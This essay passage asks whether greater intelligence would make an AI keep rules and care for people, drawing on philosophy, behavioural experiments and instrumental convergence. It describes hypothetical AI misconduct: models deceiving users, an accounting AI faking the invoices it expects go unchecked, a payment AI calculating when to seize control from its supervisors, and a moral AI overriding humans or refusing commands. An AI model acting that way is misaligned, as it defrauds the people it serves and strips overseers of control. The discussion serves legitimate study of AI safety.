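His opponent in the dialogue doubts that any human or machine has found such a concept. He says that moral intuitions work close to everyday experience but fail badly outside it. He adds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the wording, and regularly try to deceive him. davidad agrees that the deception happens. He compares the models to students who understand calculus but still make mistakes in the exam.

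The comparison would be more persuasive if there were a good way to test a model's grasp of goodness. davidad says that question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all, but that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He also says that talking to language models restored his confidence in the idea, and admits that this should make some people suspicious. A system that has learned how people talk about goodness would be skilled at appearing good even if it were not.

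### The scientists who did not back Hitler

Aaronson proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goals can point in quite different directions but are not independent. His argument doesn't rely on a theory of moral judgement. He compares a superintelligent paperclip maker to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and literature but now cares mostly about heroin. The paperclip maker would have to master moral philosophy well enough to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own aim. He thinks this is possible but far from easy to bring about.

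His historical evidence is that few great scientists backed Nazism. Some of the scientists he lists were fleeing persecution, but Max Planck and David Hilbert, whom he also mentions, were not Jewish and stayed in Germany. He says both found Hitler's ideology contemptible from beginning to end. They are better evidence than the refugees that outstanding minds tended to see through Nazism.

The usual counter-evidence is the Wannsee Conference of 20 January 1942, where fifteen senior officials met to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. In *The Participants*, Jasch and Kreutzmüller count ten who had been to university and eight with doctorates, but note that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. Eight of the fifteen had studied law.

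The Wannsee Conference doesn't show that great intellects were likely to become Nazis. Aaronson grants that some Nazis had doctorates but calls them mostly second-raters, and the men at Wannsee were not Planck's intellectual equals. Top German civil servants also often had law degrees, so the number of doctorates at the conference partly reflects the posts the attendees held.

The Wannsee Conference is much stronger evidence against Aaronson's broader claim that education improves people's goals. Jasch and Kreutzmüller list five of the participants as having joined the Nazi Party for opportunistic reasons once it was securely in power. The officials treated genocide as an administrative matter, with minutes, follow-up meetings and a draft law on whom to classify as Jewish. Their education made them better at this work but doesn't seem to have led them to question it.

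The word "second-rater" also makes Aaronson's claim hard to test. He writes that Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party and is among the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, is exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. If a thinker's politics affect how highly we rate his work, the best thinkers will always seem to have had good politics. Aaronson offers only a list of names. A fair test would grade German academics on their work published before 1933, with their names removed, and then compare the share of the best who joined the party with the share of the rest.

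He also thinks the Allies won partly because they were more moral, which attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. A good cause has that advantage when talented people are free to choose sides. Germany lost physicists because they could leave, but a machine with a bad goal would keep all of its ability.

Aaronson has since become less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. He remains sceptical of the strongest forms of the thesis, which he compares to believing that a PhD makes a person no less likely to become a Nazi.

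### Why a machine might keep the goal it has

Aaronson finds it strange that a machine could master moral philosophy and never use it to change its goal. Häggström's explanation was that a machine judges any new goal by the one it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same explanation in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another page from the online supplement to their book. Their example is an AI whose single overriding goal is to build tiny titanium cubes. As it gets smarter, it gets better at building cubes, but it doesn't exchange its goal for friendship or justice, because that would lead to fewer cubes. Dung gives a human parallel. If I want my football team to win, I have a reason to keep wanting it, because otherwise I might join the other side.

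Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to build a machine this simple. They expect an AI to have many strange and sometimes competing drives, and they think its aims might shift as it became smarter. They explain the direction of that shift by distinguishing what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving, and if he thinks clearly about it, he may act on the second desire. An AI might also change itself to want what it wants to want, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those second-order desires to be strange as well, so its aims would change without coming any closer to human kindness.

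People often revise their aims. Suppose that at 25 Ruth wanted above all to become a partner in a large accounting firm, but at 40 she turned down a partnership to look after her father. She may have wanted the partnership only for security and respect, and found other ways to get them. If so, her final goals never changed. But sometimes people's final goals do change. A man who grew up despising immigrants may come to be ashamed of it, and his new attitude isn't just a better way of getting what he wanted before.

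Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but they call this a contingent fact about people rather than a law for every mind. It may happen because people enjoy being someone that those they admire would approve of, a drive the researcher Steven Byrnes calls approval reward. A man who is ashamed of his prejudice already had a desire that the prejudice conflicted with. A machine without such a desire might follow the same reasoning and feel no pressure to change.

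The titanium-cube argument is sound for an agent that has one clear goal and consistently judges everything by it. It applies much less to an agent with a mixture of aims, which both camps expect. Aaronson suggests that future AIs might have partial or malleable goals, and that if one of those goals were to pursue and apply wisdom, the AI would rule out killing people for paperclips. An agent with mixed aims could become more or less decent depending on which aims it starts with and how strong each one is, and reflection could make it kinder if it was already somewhat kind.

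### A moral AI that people might not want

Even a superintelligence that always did what was right might not do what people wanted. Dung notes that it might bring about human extinction if extinction were morally good. In that case, he says, we probably ought not to resist.

Total utilitarianism, a well-known moral theory, holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness. Suppose the resources that support 8 billion people could instead run 80 billion digital minds, each as happy as a person. Total happiness would be ten times as large, so a machine that accepted the theory might see replacing us as a duty. Under many other moral theories, killing people is wrong even when it increases total happiness. Philosophers disagree about which theory is true, so nobody can be sure that a machine that found the moral truth would spare us.

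Dung's advice not to resist is also hard to follow, because people would have to know that the machine was right. A machine that was mistaken or lying could offer an argument that looked just as good, and if its reasoning was too long for anyone to check, people could not tell the difference.

Less extreme conflicts are easier to imagine. A superintelligence might conclude that factory farming is a terrible wrong and shut it down, against the wishes of farmers and nearly everyone who eats meat. It might also break laws it judged unjust. Railton wants artificial agents to be able to refuse some commands, and compares them to young children who object to an unfair rule. If a superintelligence misjudged what is fair, though, people might not be able to overrule it as parents can overrule a child.

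## Why intelligent people follow rules

Ruth, the building firm's accountant, could have paid a supplier that no longer existed, but she never did. Perhaps she was afraid of the auditor, cared what her colleagues would think, didn't want to hurt the owner, or just thought people shouldn't falsify accounts. The argument from clever people holds only if her restraint came from her intelligence, or from something else that a machine would also have.

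Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, divide the possible motives into four:

- *Intrinsic respect for rules* is a willingness to follow a rule apart from reward, punishment, others' expectations or others' welfare.
- *Extrinsic incentives* are rewards and punishments, including gains and losses of reputation.
- *Social expectations* are beliefs about what other people do and what they approve of.
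- *Social preferences* are concerns about how one's behaviour affects others.

To separate these motives, they ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 people, nearly all of them online workers in the United States.

### A red light with nobody watching

Each participant had to move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, which came after 12 seconds, but that moving as fast as possible would earn the most money. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who waited typically earned 35 cents and people who didn't earned 85. Participants were anonymous and alone, and moving before the light turned green carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

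Even so, 70 per cent of them waited. In another version, the researchers first checked that people understood what waiting would cost, and 58 per cent waited. The figure was 60 per cent both when a cross above a grey area replaced the traffic light and among students in a Nottingham laboratory. In a similar task that other researchers ran in five countries, 56 per cent followed a rule to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow bucket paid more.

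Giving up 50 cents to obey a rule is a much smaller test than Ruth faced. Participants may also have wanted to please the experimenters. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule involves somebody demanding a certain behaviour, so the response to that demand is part of what they are studying. That is reasonable, but people who obey a scientist for 12 seconds might still cheat on their taxes.

One attempt to repeat the result failed in 2021, when only 25 per cent of participants waited. The researchers distrust this figure because 60 per cent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. Of those who said they had not, 32 per cent waited. The other samples agree well, so the original result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the share who wait may depend heavily on who takes part.

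The last set of experiments added further motives one at a time:

| What happened if someone jumped the light | Share who waited | Share who would wait regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 27% |
| The Red Cross lost a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| The same, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

The right-hand column comes from separate participants, who said what they would do if various proportions of other people waited, or disapproved of jumping the light. Only the first figure in that column measures intrinsic respect for rules, because in the other rows people also had a charity or a penalty to consider.

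### Incentives and the long view

With a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, jumping the light is still worth about 77 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for waiting. With a 90 per cent chance, it is worth less than 9 cents. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 59 per cent. People behaved roughly in line with these averages. The 10 per cent risk made almost no difference to rule-following, while the 90 per cent risk raised it by 16 percentage points. Even then, about a fifth of people jumped the light.

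Intelligence strengthens this motive most directly of the four, because it helps people see where their interests lie. The best evidence comes from economists who study the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each player gets £3 a round if both cooperate and £1 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets £5, and the partner gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

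Suppose there is a three-in-four chance of another round after each one, and that a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. The game lasts four rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns £12. Cheating at the start earns £5, then £1 a round for an average of three more rounds, or £8 in all. But if the chance of another round is only one in four, cooperation earns £4 and cheating about £5.33. A clever player is better at seeing that cheating earns less in the first game and more in the second.

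In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) divided people into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores and had them play repeated games. An earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), reports that both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others.

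The effect was strong in games where a quick gain brought a later loss. In games without that conflict, the two kinds of group behaved similarly. When the researchers made further rounds of the prisoner's dilemma less likely, the more intelligent groups also had trouble cooperating. So intelligence seems to have made people better at following their long-term interests, which happened to favour cooperation in some of the games.

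Intelligent players were also less cooperative when they knew they were more intelligent than their partners. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, where both players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred when the two agreements were not very unequal.

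*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), by the same three economists, found that groups of mixed intelligence cooperated more overall than groups separated by intelligence. However, the more intelligent players did worse in mixed groups than among themselves, while the less intelligent players did better. All the players would count as ordinary on any scale that included a superintelligence, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a much larger gap.

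### Intelligence and crime

Criminologists usually find that offenders score about 8 to 10 points lower on IQ tests than other people. This gap doesn't seem to be the result of clever offenders avoiding getting caught, at least among teenagers. In *IQ and Delinquency* (1988), Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva studied young people in Dunedin, New Zealand, and found that those who admitted to offences but had no police record scored no higher than those the police had caught.

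Family background explains some of the link between intelligence and obeying the law. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) compared the military test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men with their convictions for violence. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction, but the link was only about half as strong when full brothers were compared with each other as it was in the whole population. Much of the link therefore came from things that brothers share, such as their parents and neighbourhood. The rest could have several causes. A boy who struggles at school may plan badly, but he may also have worse job prospects and so less to lose by going to prison.

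These studies provide little evidence about exceptionally intelligent people, because such people are rare in any sample. The criminologist J. C. Oleson studied them directly for *Criminal Genius* (2016). He surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and a comparison group of 756 with an average of about 115, asking whether they had committed any of 72 offences. He also interviewed 44 people. The high-IQ group reported more offending.

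Oleson's participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through a society for people with high IQs. People who join such a society and agree to describe their crimes may not be typical, and they may remember or admit more than others do. The study therefore can't show that genius leads to crime. But it gives reason to doubt that the benefits of intelligence seen in the ordinary range continue at the top, which is the part the argument from clever people relies on.

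### Caring what others would think

Even people who are alone and anonymous have ideas about what others would think of them. When Gächter and colleagues described the traffic-light task to people who had never done it, nearly 80 per cent thought most people would consider waiting very appropriate, and 90 per cent thought most would consider jumping the light inappropriate. The rule served no purpose, but its existence was enough to create these expectations.

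People were also more willing to wait if they expected others to. 28.5 per cent said they would wait if at most a fifth of other participants were going to, and 56 per cent said they would if more than four-fifths were. In a separate experiment, people did the task while watching recorded movements of others. Seeing even one person in a group jump the light reduced rule-following by about eight percentage points, whereas seeing everyone wait made little difference. When all six others jumped the light, 55 per cent of people still waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody else.

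More intelligent people should be better at working out what others expect, but this will lead them to follow rules only if they also care about meeting those expectations.

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes caring about rules to approval reward, a drive that makes it feel good to do what admired people would approve of, even when no one is watching. For example, if Zoe is paying attention to you and seems pleased, you feel pleased too, so you want her to like what you are doing. The feeling then extends to times when Zoe is absent and you only imagine her reaction. On this account, someone who needs three months to save for a car can feel good now because they are proud of the plan.

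Byrnes thinks the drive depends on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but he calls these groups hypothesised and says nobody has worked out all the details. The traffic-light experiments fit his account, since people who were more prone to shame were also more likely to wait, but they don't test it against the alternatives. Someone who would wait whatever other participants thought might respect rules for their own sake, or might be imagining how her mother would react.

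Byrnes uses the hypothesis to explain why it would be hard to give a machine the same motive by rewarding good behaviour. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn only a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than pride in following them, and to be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

The AI that replaced Ruth shows how this could happen. Suppose the owner checks 10 invoices out of every 100 and rewards the AI for each one that looks right. The AI earns ten rewards if it handles all 100 honestly, but it earns the same ten if it is honest only about the ones it expects him to check and cuts corners on the other 90. It can also earn a reward for a false invoice if it learns to make it look genuine. The owner can reward only what he sees, so he can't reward honesty more than a good imitation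 of it.

Byrnes argues that approval reward is different because it responds to thoughts as well as visible behaviour. Ruth would feel ashamed while planning a false payment, even if nobody was watching. To get the same effect in a machine, an engineer would need a reward that depended on its thoughts, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to build one that works like the human drive.

His argument is strongest for a machine that can tell when someone is watching. If the owner picked the ten invoices at random after the AI had finished, the AI would have to make all 100 look right. The easiest way for a simple system to do that might be to get them right. A more capable system might find it easier to fake them, or work out which invoices he usually picks. Greater intelligence would therefore make this kind of training less reliable.

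Even in humans, approval reward supports whatever rules the people they admire hold. One of Byrnes's readers said he replaced his imagined judge with a fictional character he had chosen, and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. That is only one person's account of himself, but history has many worse cases. The officials at the Wannsee Conference, for example, were surrounded by colleagues who approved of what they were doing. Gächter and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes follow rules that demand atrocities.

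### Concern for those who would be hurt

Adding the Red Cross donation raised rule-following by only about seven percentage points. Nearly four in ten people still jumped the light, gaining about 50 cents for themselves and losing the charity a dollar. This may understate how much people care about others, because reducing a donation to a large organisation is much less vivid than hurting someone they know.

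Intelligence can help people foresee who will be hurt, and Railton's work on children suggests that learning about other people and learning to care about them may develop together. But caring about others gives no reason to follow a rule when breaking it would hurt nobody. Someone very intelligent will be better at finding such cases, and may also be better at convincing themselves that a case is one when it isn't. If Ruth had wanted a new car, she could have thought of several reasons why a rich owner would never miss the money.

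### Rules as aids for limited minds

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an *archangel*, a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. In any new situation, the archangel would see all the consequences of each possible action and choose the best action, so it would not need general rules such as "keep your promises". Hare placed the *prole* at the other extreme. A prole can't reason like this at all and has to rely on principles learned from others.

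Real people are somewhere between the two. They can sometimes think a case through, but usually they lack the time or the facts, and they tend to favour themselves. A driver who is late for a meeting may sincerely believe that a junction is empty and that running the red light would be harmless. He will be wrong often enough that he does better to stop at every red light, even though this sometimes wastes a minute. Hare therefore thinks people should train themselves to follow good rules firmly, and do their critical thinking when rules conflict or when they are choosing which rules to adopt.

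If people respect rules because their minds are limited, greater intelligence weakens that reason. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary from the University of Oxford, says that people need general laws because they can process only so much information, are prone to bias and find it hard to coordinate, and that agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Anders Sandberg, in the talk *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, similarly describes institutions from queues to markets as ways for people with limited minds to live together in peace and prosperity.

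Hare's archangel would still behave well without rules to guide it, because Hare, a utilitarian, gave it good aims as well as great intelligence. It gives equal weight to what everyone wants. A superintelligence with the same knowledge but some other goal would have just as little need for rules as a guide, and it would use its freedom to pursue that goal.

Some rules would remain useful to any mind. Even a perfect driver has to know which side of the road everyone else uses, and can't work that out from first principles. Rules may also exist for the benefit of observers, whose own limits remain when the person they are watching becomes more intelligent.

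Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, develop the second idea. Their example is two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who share the cleaning. If they each clean when they think it is their turn, Alice can skip it when she is ill, which suits them both. But she can also skip it when she feels lazy and say she is overworked, and Bob can't tell the difference. A rule that she cleans every Sunday removes that excuse, though it means she sometimes has to clean when she is ill.

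Lie-Panis and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. Each person decides whether to contribute to a common good, and others then decide whether to trust them. In normal times, contributing requires a small sacrifice, γ, but during hardship it requires a much larger one. Being trusted in the next round is worth b. Each person's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit in the next round counts compared with one now. The chance that someone who shirks without a good reason will pass for someone in hardship is ε.

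Under a flexible rule, which forgives people who seem to be in hardship, a shirker saves γ but loses the next person's trust with probability 1 − ε. It is therefore worth contributing in normal conditions only if:

δ ≥ γ / ((1 − ε)b)

Under a rigid rule, every shirker loses that trust, so the condition is δ ≥ γ / b. Suppose that γ is 0.5, b is 2 and a false excuse works 40 per cent of the time. People then need a patience of at least about 0.42 to contribute under the flexible rule, but only 0.25 under the rigid one. People whose patience falls between those levels are opportunists, who contribute under the rigid rule but make excuses under the flexible one.

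The rigid rule can lead people to contribute even when they lose more than others gain. In one of the model's examples, a person who contributes during hardship loses 2 and gives everyone else only 0.75, yet the most patient people do it anyway to protect their reputations. Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that flexible rules work better where people are patient and excuses are easy to check, as among close friends. Rigid rules can sustain cooperation among strangers, where flexible ones would fail. Neither kind of rule works if people are too impatient.

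The paper contains no new data. Its explanation fits some familiar facts. For example, people give up seats more readily to someone in late pregnancy than to someone in early pregnancy, whose need may be as great but is harder to see. Other explanations fit too, and Lie-Panis and colleagues say theirs is meant to add to them.

Hare's archangel doesn't need rules to decide what to do. But the people around it can't check its reasoning, and a cleverer agent can probably produce better excuses, which means a higher ε in the model. The model therefore implies that people would have more reason to hold such an agent to rigid rules than to hold one another to them. Whether the agent would have any reason to comply depends on how much it needs their trust, which depends on its power as much as on its intelligence.

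### Expecting kindness from clever machines

People seem to assume that intelligence brings good motives as well as good judgement. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, 2026). Participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, and their ratings included how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected him or it to be.

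The later studies separated two meanings of "moral". *Moral competence* is understanding moral norms, foreseeing which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why. *Moral motivation* is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. This is instrumental intelligence, which people with immoral goals can also have.

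In one study, 362 people rated either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, first with very low intelligence and then with superhuman intelligence after a breakthrough. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. So people expected a machine that had become better at reaching its goals to care more about others, and they expected a larger increase in the machine than in the man.

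Some of that increase may be reasonable. A machine with very low intelligence might not be able to care about anything, so a low first rating could reflect inability rather than bad motives. One of the three questions about motivation asked whether OmegaAI was unbiased and impartial, which people may expect of any machine that works well. The studies used short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people might judge a system differently after using it for a year.

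In most of the studies, greater intelligence made participants trust the AI more, but its effect on how dangerous they thought it was varied. In the last study, 365 people said directly how much they expected each quality to change, and on average they expected both trustworthiness and danger to increase. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent AI as better able to do harm but less likely to want to.

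Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but they attribute this mostly to companies' efforts to train systems to behave well. If they are right, people who think the good behaviour comes from intelligence may see less need for the training that produces it.

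## Whether an agent much stronger than everyone else would keep the rules

A person who fears prison or wants to keep her customers has a reason to follow rules, but only because other people can jail her or take their business elsewhere. If an agent became so strong that nobody could do either, only its other motives, such as kindness or respect for the rules themselves, would restrain it, and it might not have those. Whether an AI could become that strong is a separate question, but an old debate in philosophy bears on how it would behave if it did.

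### Justice among rough equals

In Plato's *Republic*, a character called Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon thinks anyone with the ring would do much the same. He sees justice as a bargain between people who would like to wrong others but are more afraid of being wronged themselves. He thinks a man strong enough never to be wronged would be mad to agree to it.

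Plato's own answer, spoken by Socrates, is that injustice disorders the soul, so the shepherd harms himself even if nobody catches him. This argument depends on what human souls are like. Socrates describes a tyrant whose appetites grow until they rule him, but a machine whose only goal is to compute the decimals of pi need not have such appetites.

Thomas Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others, and that people are even more equal in mind than in body. No one is therefore safe from others for long, which gives everyone a reason to accept a common power that keeps the peace. But in chapter 31 he says that if any man had been irresistibly powerful, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

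In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. If there were a superintelligence, we would be the weak creatures, and we would have to hope that it had something like human compassion. Hume knew that compassion often fails, and wrote that Europeans had felt so superior to the native peoples of the Americas that they abandoned justice, and even humanity, towards them.

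Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion because they think we owe justice to infants and others who can't defend themselves. Even if they're right, Hume's example is still a warning about how the strong actually behave.

The philosopher David Gauthier made the most careful attempt to show that self-interest alone can support honesty. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements, even when cheating would gain them more in the moment, as long as others can tell to some extent who is disposed to cheat. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (£3 each if both cooperate, £1 each if both cheat, £5 for cheating a cooperator). Suppose Anna cooperates only with people she believes will cooperate, always recognises those who will, and spots a cheat with probability d. A cheat who meets her earns 5 −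 4d pounds on average and a cooperator earns £3, so cooperators do better if she spots more than half of all cheats.

This argument gives a superintelligence much less reason to be honest with people, because it might easily tell what they intend while they could hardly tell what it intends. And being excluded from cooperation matters only to an agent that wants what the others have to offer. Gauthier accepted this consequence and said that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

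### When breaking the rules pays

A simple model shows how strength changes the decision. Suppose that keeping the rules is worth C to an agent. Breaking them is worth W if the agent succeeds and L if it fails, and the chance of success is p. On average, breaking the rules is worth pW + (1 − p)L, so it pays when:

p > (C − L) / (W − L)

An AI that handles payments for ten thousand firms and the tax office could keep working under supervision, which is worth 10 to it, or try to take control of the system from its supervisors. Success would be worth 30 and failure −100, because the supervisors would shut it down. The attempt is the better option only if its chance of success is above 110/130, or about 85 per cent. At 50 per cent, the attempt is worth −35, so the AI keeps working under supervision. At 95 per cent, it is worth 23.5, so the AI makes the attempt. The AI's goals and its record up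 to that point are the same in both cases.

An agent with a 95 per cent chance of success would still keep the rules if cooperation were worth much more to it. It would also keep them if breaking a rule left it worse off, as guilt does a person, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

| Case | Value of keeping the rules | Value of breaking them at 95% | Chance of success above which breaking pays |
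|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 23.5 | 84.6% |
| Cooperation is worth 28 | 28 | 23.5 | 98.5% |
| Breaking a rule costs 15 | 10 | 8.5 | 96.2% |

With a 99 per cent chance of success, however, the AI would break the rules in all three cases. When success is certain, the penalty for failure no longer matters. The AI then keeps the rules only if cooperation and its scruple against breaking them are together worth more to it than the prize. With these figures, either a scruple worth more than 20 or cooperation worth more than 30 would restrain it however strong it became.

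The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the agent weighs everything on a single scale. Ruth may never have weighed up the false payments, which the model can represent only by giving them a very large negative weight. In the model, greater intelligence helps the agent find plans that are more likely to work and estimate how likely they are to work. An overconfident machine might try a plan too early and fail, which would at least warn people.

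### What power does to people

Economists have measured what happens when the weaker party can no longer resist. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. In the *dictator game*, the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues combined the results of many ultimatum experiments in 2004 and found that the average offer was about 40 per cent of the money. Christoph Engel did the same for dictator games in 2011 and found that the average gift was about 28 per cent, and that 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing.

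In experiments with the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give a stranger who has no say, most people gave something. But the sums were usually small, and people may give partly because the game seems to call for it. The economist John List found in 2007 that far fewer players gave anything when they could also take money from the stranger, and a very powerful AI would be able to take from others too.

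Samuel Bendahan and colleagues varied power more directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total earnings. In a study of 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options. In a second study, of 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. Powerful leaders with high testosterone were the most corrupt. This fits LeCun's view that the urge to dominate is hormonal, but the finding comes from only one study.

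Some well-known findings about power have failed to replicate, especially those from experiments that only made people feel powerful. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that 42 people who held either expansive or contracted poses for two minutes differed afterwards in testosterone and willingness to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, although the expansive posers said they felt more powerful. In 2016 a large project led by Charles Ebersole failed to reproduce a finding that people became worse at taking another person's perspective after remembering a time when they had power. The gap between ultimatum and dictator games is much more reliable, because many laboratories have found it with real money.

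Power may also affect different people in opposite ways. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral was unimportant to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it was important. If this is right, the motives someone already has when they gain power matter most. None of these experiments made anyone too powerful for the law to restrain, and all the participants had consciences that evolved and developed among people about as strong as they were.

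### Whether most goals make power worth seeking

The value of 30 that the AI would get from controlling the payment system was an assumption in the model. Bostrom's idea of *instrumental convergence* gives a general reason to expect such control to be worth a lot. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same means. He lists staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, and having better technology and more resources, and later writers added power. A machine that wanted to cure disease would have the same reasons as the pi-calculating machine to want more computers and to avoid being switched off.

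Even if power would be useful, it may not be worth pursuing. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He points out that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly say that countries can want power without wanting to obliterate every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival countries.

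In the model, Gallow's objection is about what an agent would give up and risk by trying, both of which shrink as the agent gets stronger. Thorstad's is about scruples, which need not shrink, but he has to give a reason to expect an AI to have them. He argues that language models understand morality well, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is some evidence of understanding, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had a great deal to gain, because GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing.

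#### Agents with random goals

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all the desires she could have. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is no more likely to prefer seizing a power station than to prefer the alternative, whatever she could achieve by seizing it.

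He does find that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She is also more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can see ten prizes, one of which is available each day, and she can take that day's prize or wait for a later one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times out of ten she waits.

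However, an agent that wants more choices may risk its survival to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so she will probably play if she plans ahead and sticks to her plan. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

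Even the third tendency is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

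Much of the disagreement is about what to call power. Both philosophers find that random goals make an agent more likely to keep its options open, but Gallow denies that having more choices later amounts to power in any ordinary sense. He also allows Sia to care about how things come about, while Tarsney's agents care only about how things end. Sia might therefore not want to interrupt her calculations to take over the world, even if she could use the extra computers. Tarsney accepts that an AI might dislike seeking power, but says that if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

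Tarsney also proves that some positions can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of a half and leave the others with a sixth each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good would choose the first position, because it could rule out the terrible outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest would choose the second, because it would have a half chance of getting that outcome instead of a third.

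When every kind of power has drawbacks, agents often have to choose between kinds, so instrumental convergence often predicts little about what they will do. But an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little need to choose. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even those agents might not seek it if they expected to do very well without it or if seeking it meant giving up a lot.

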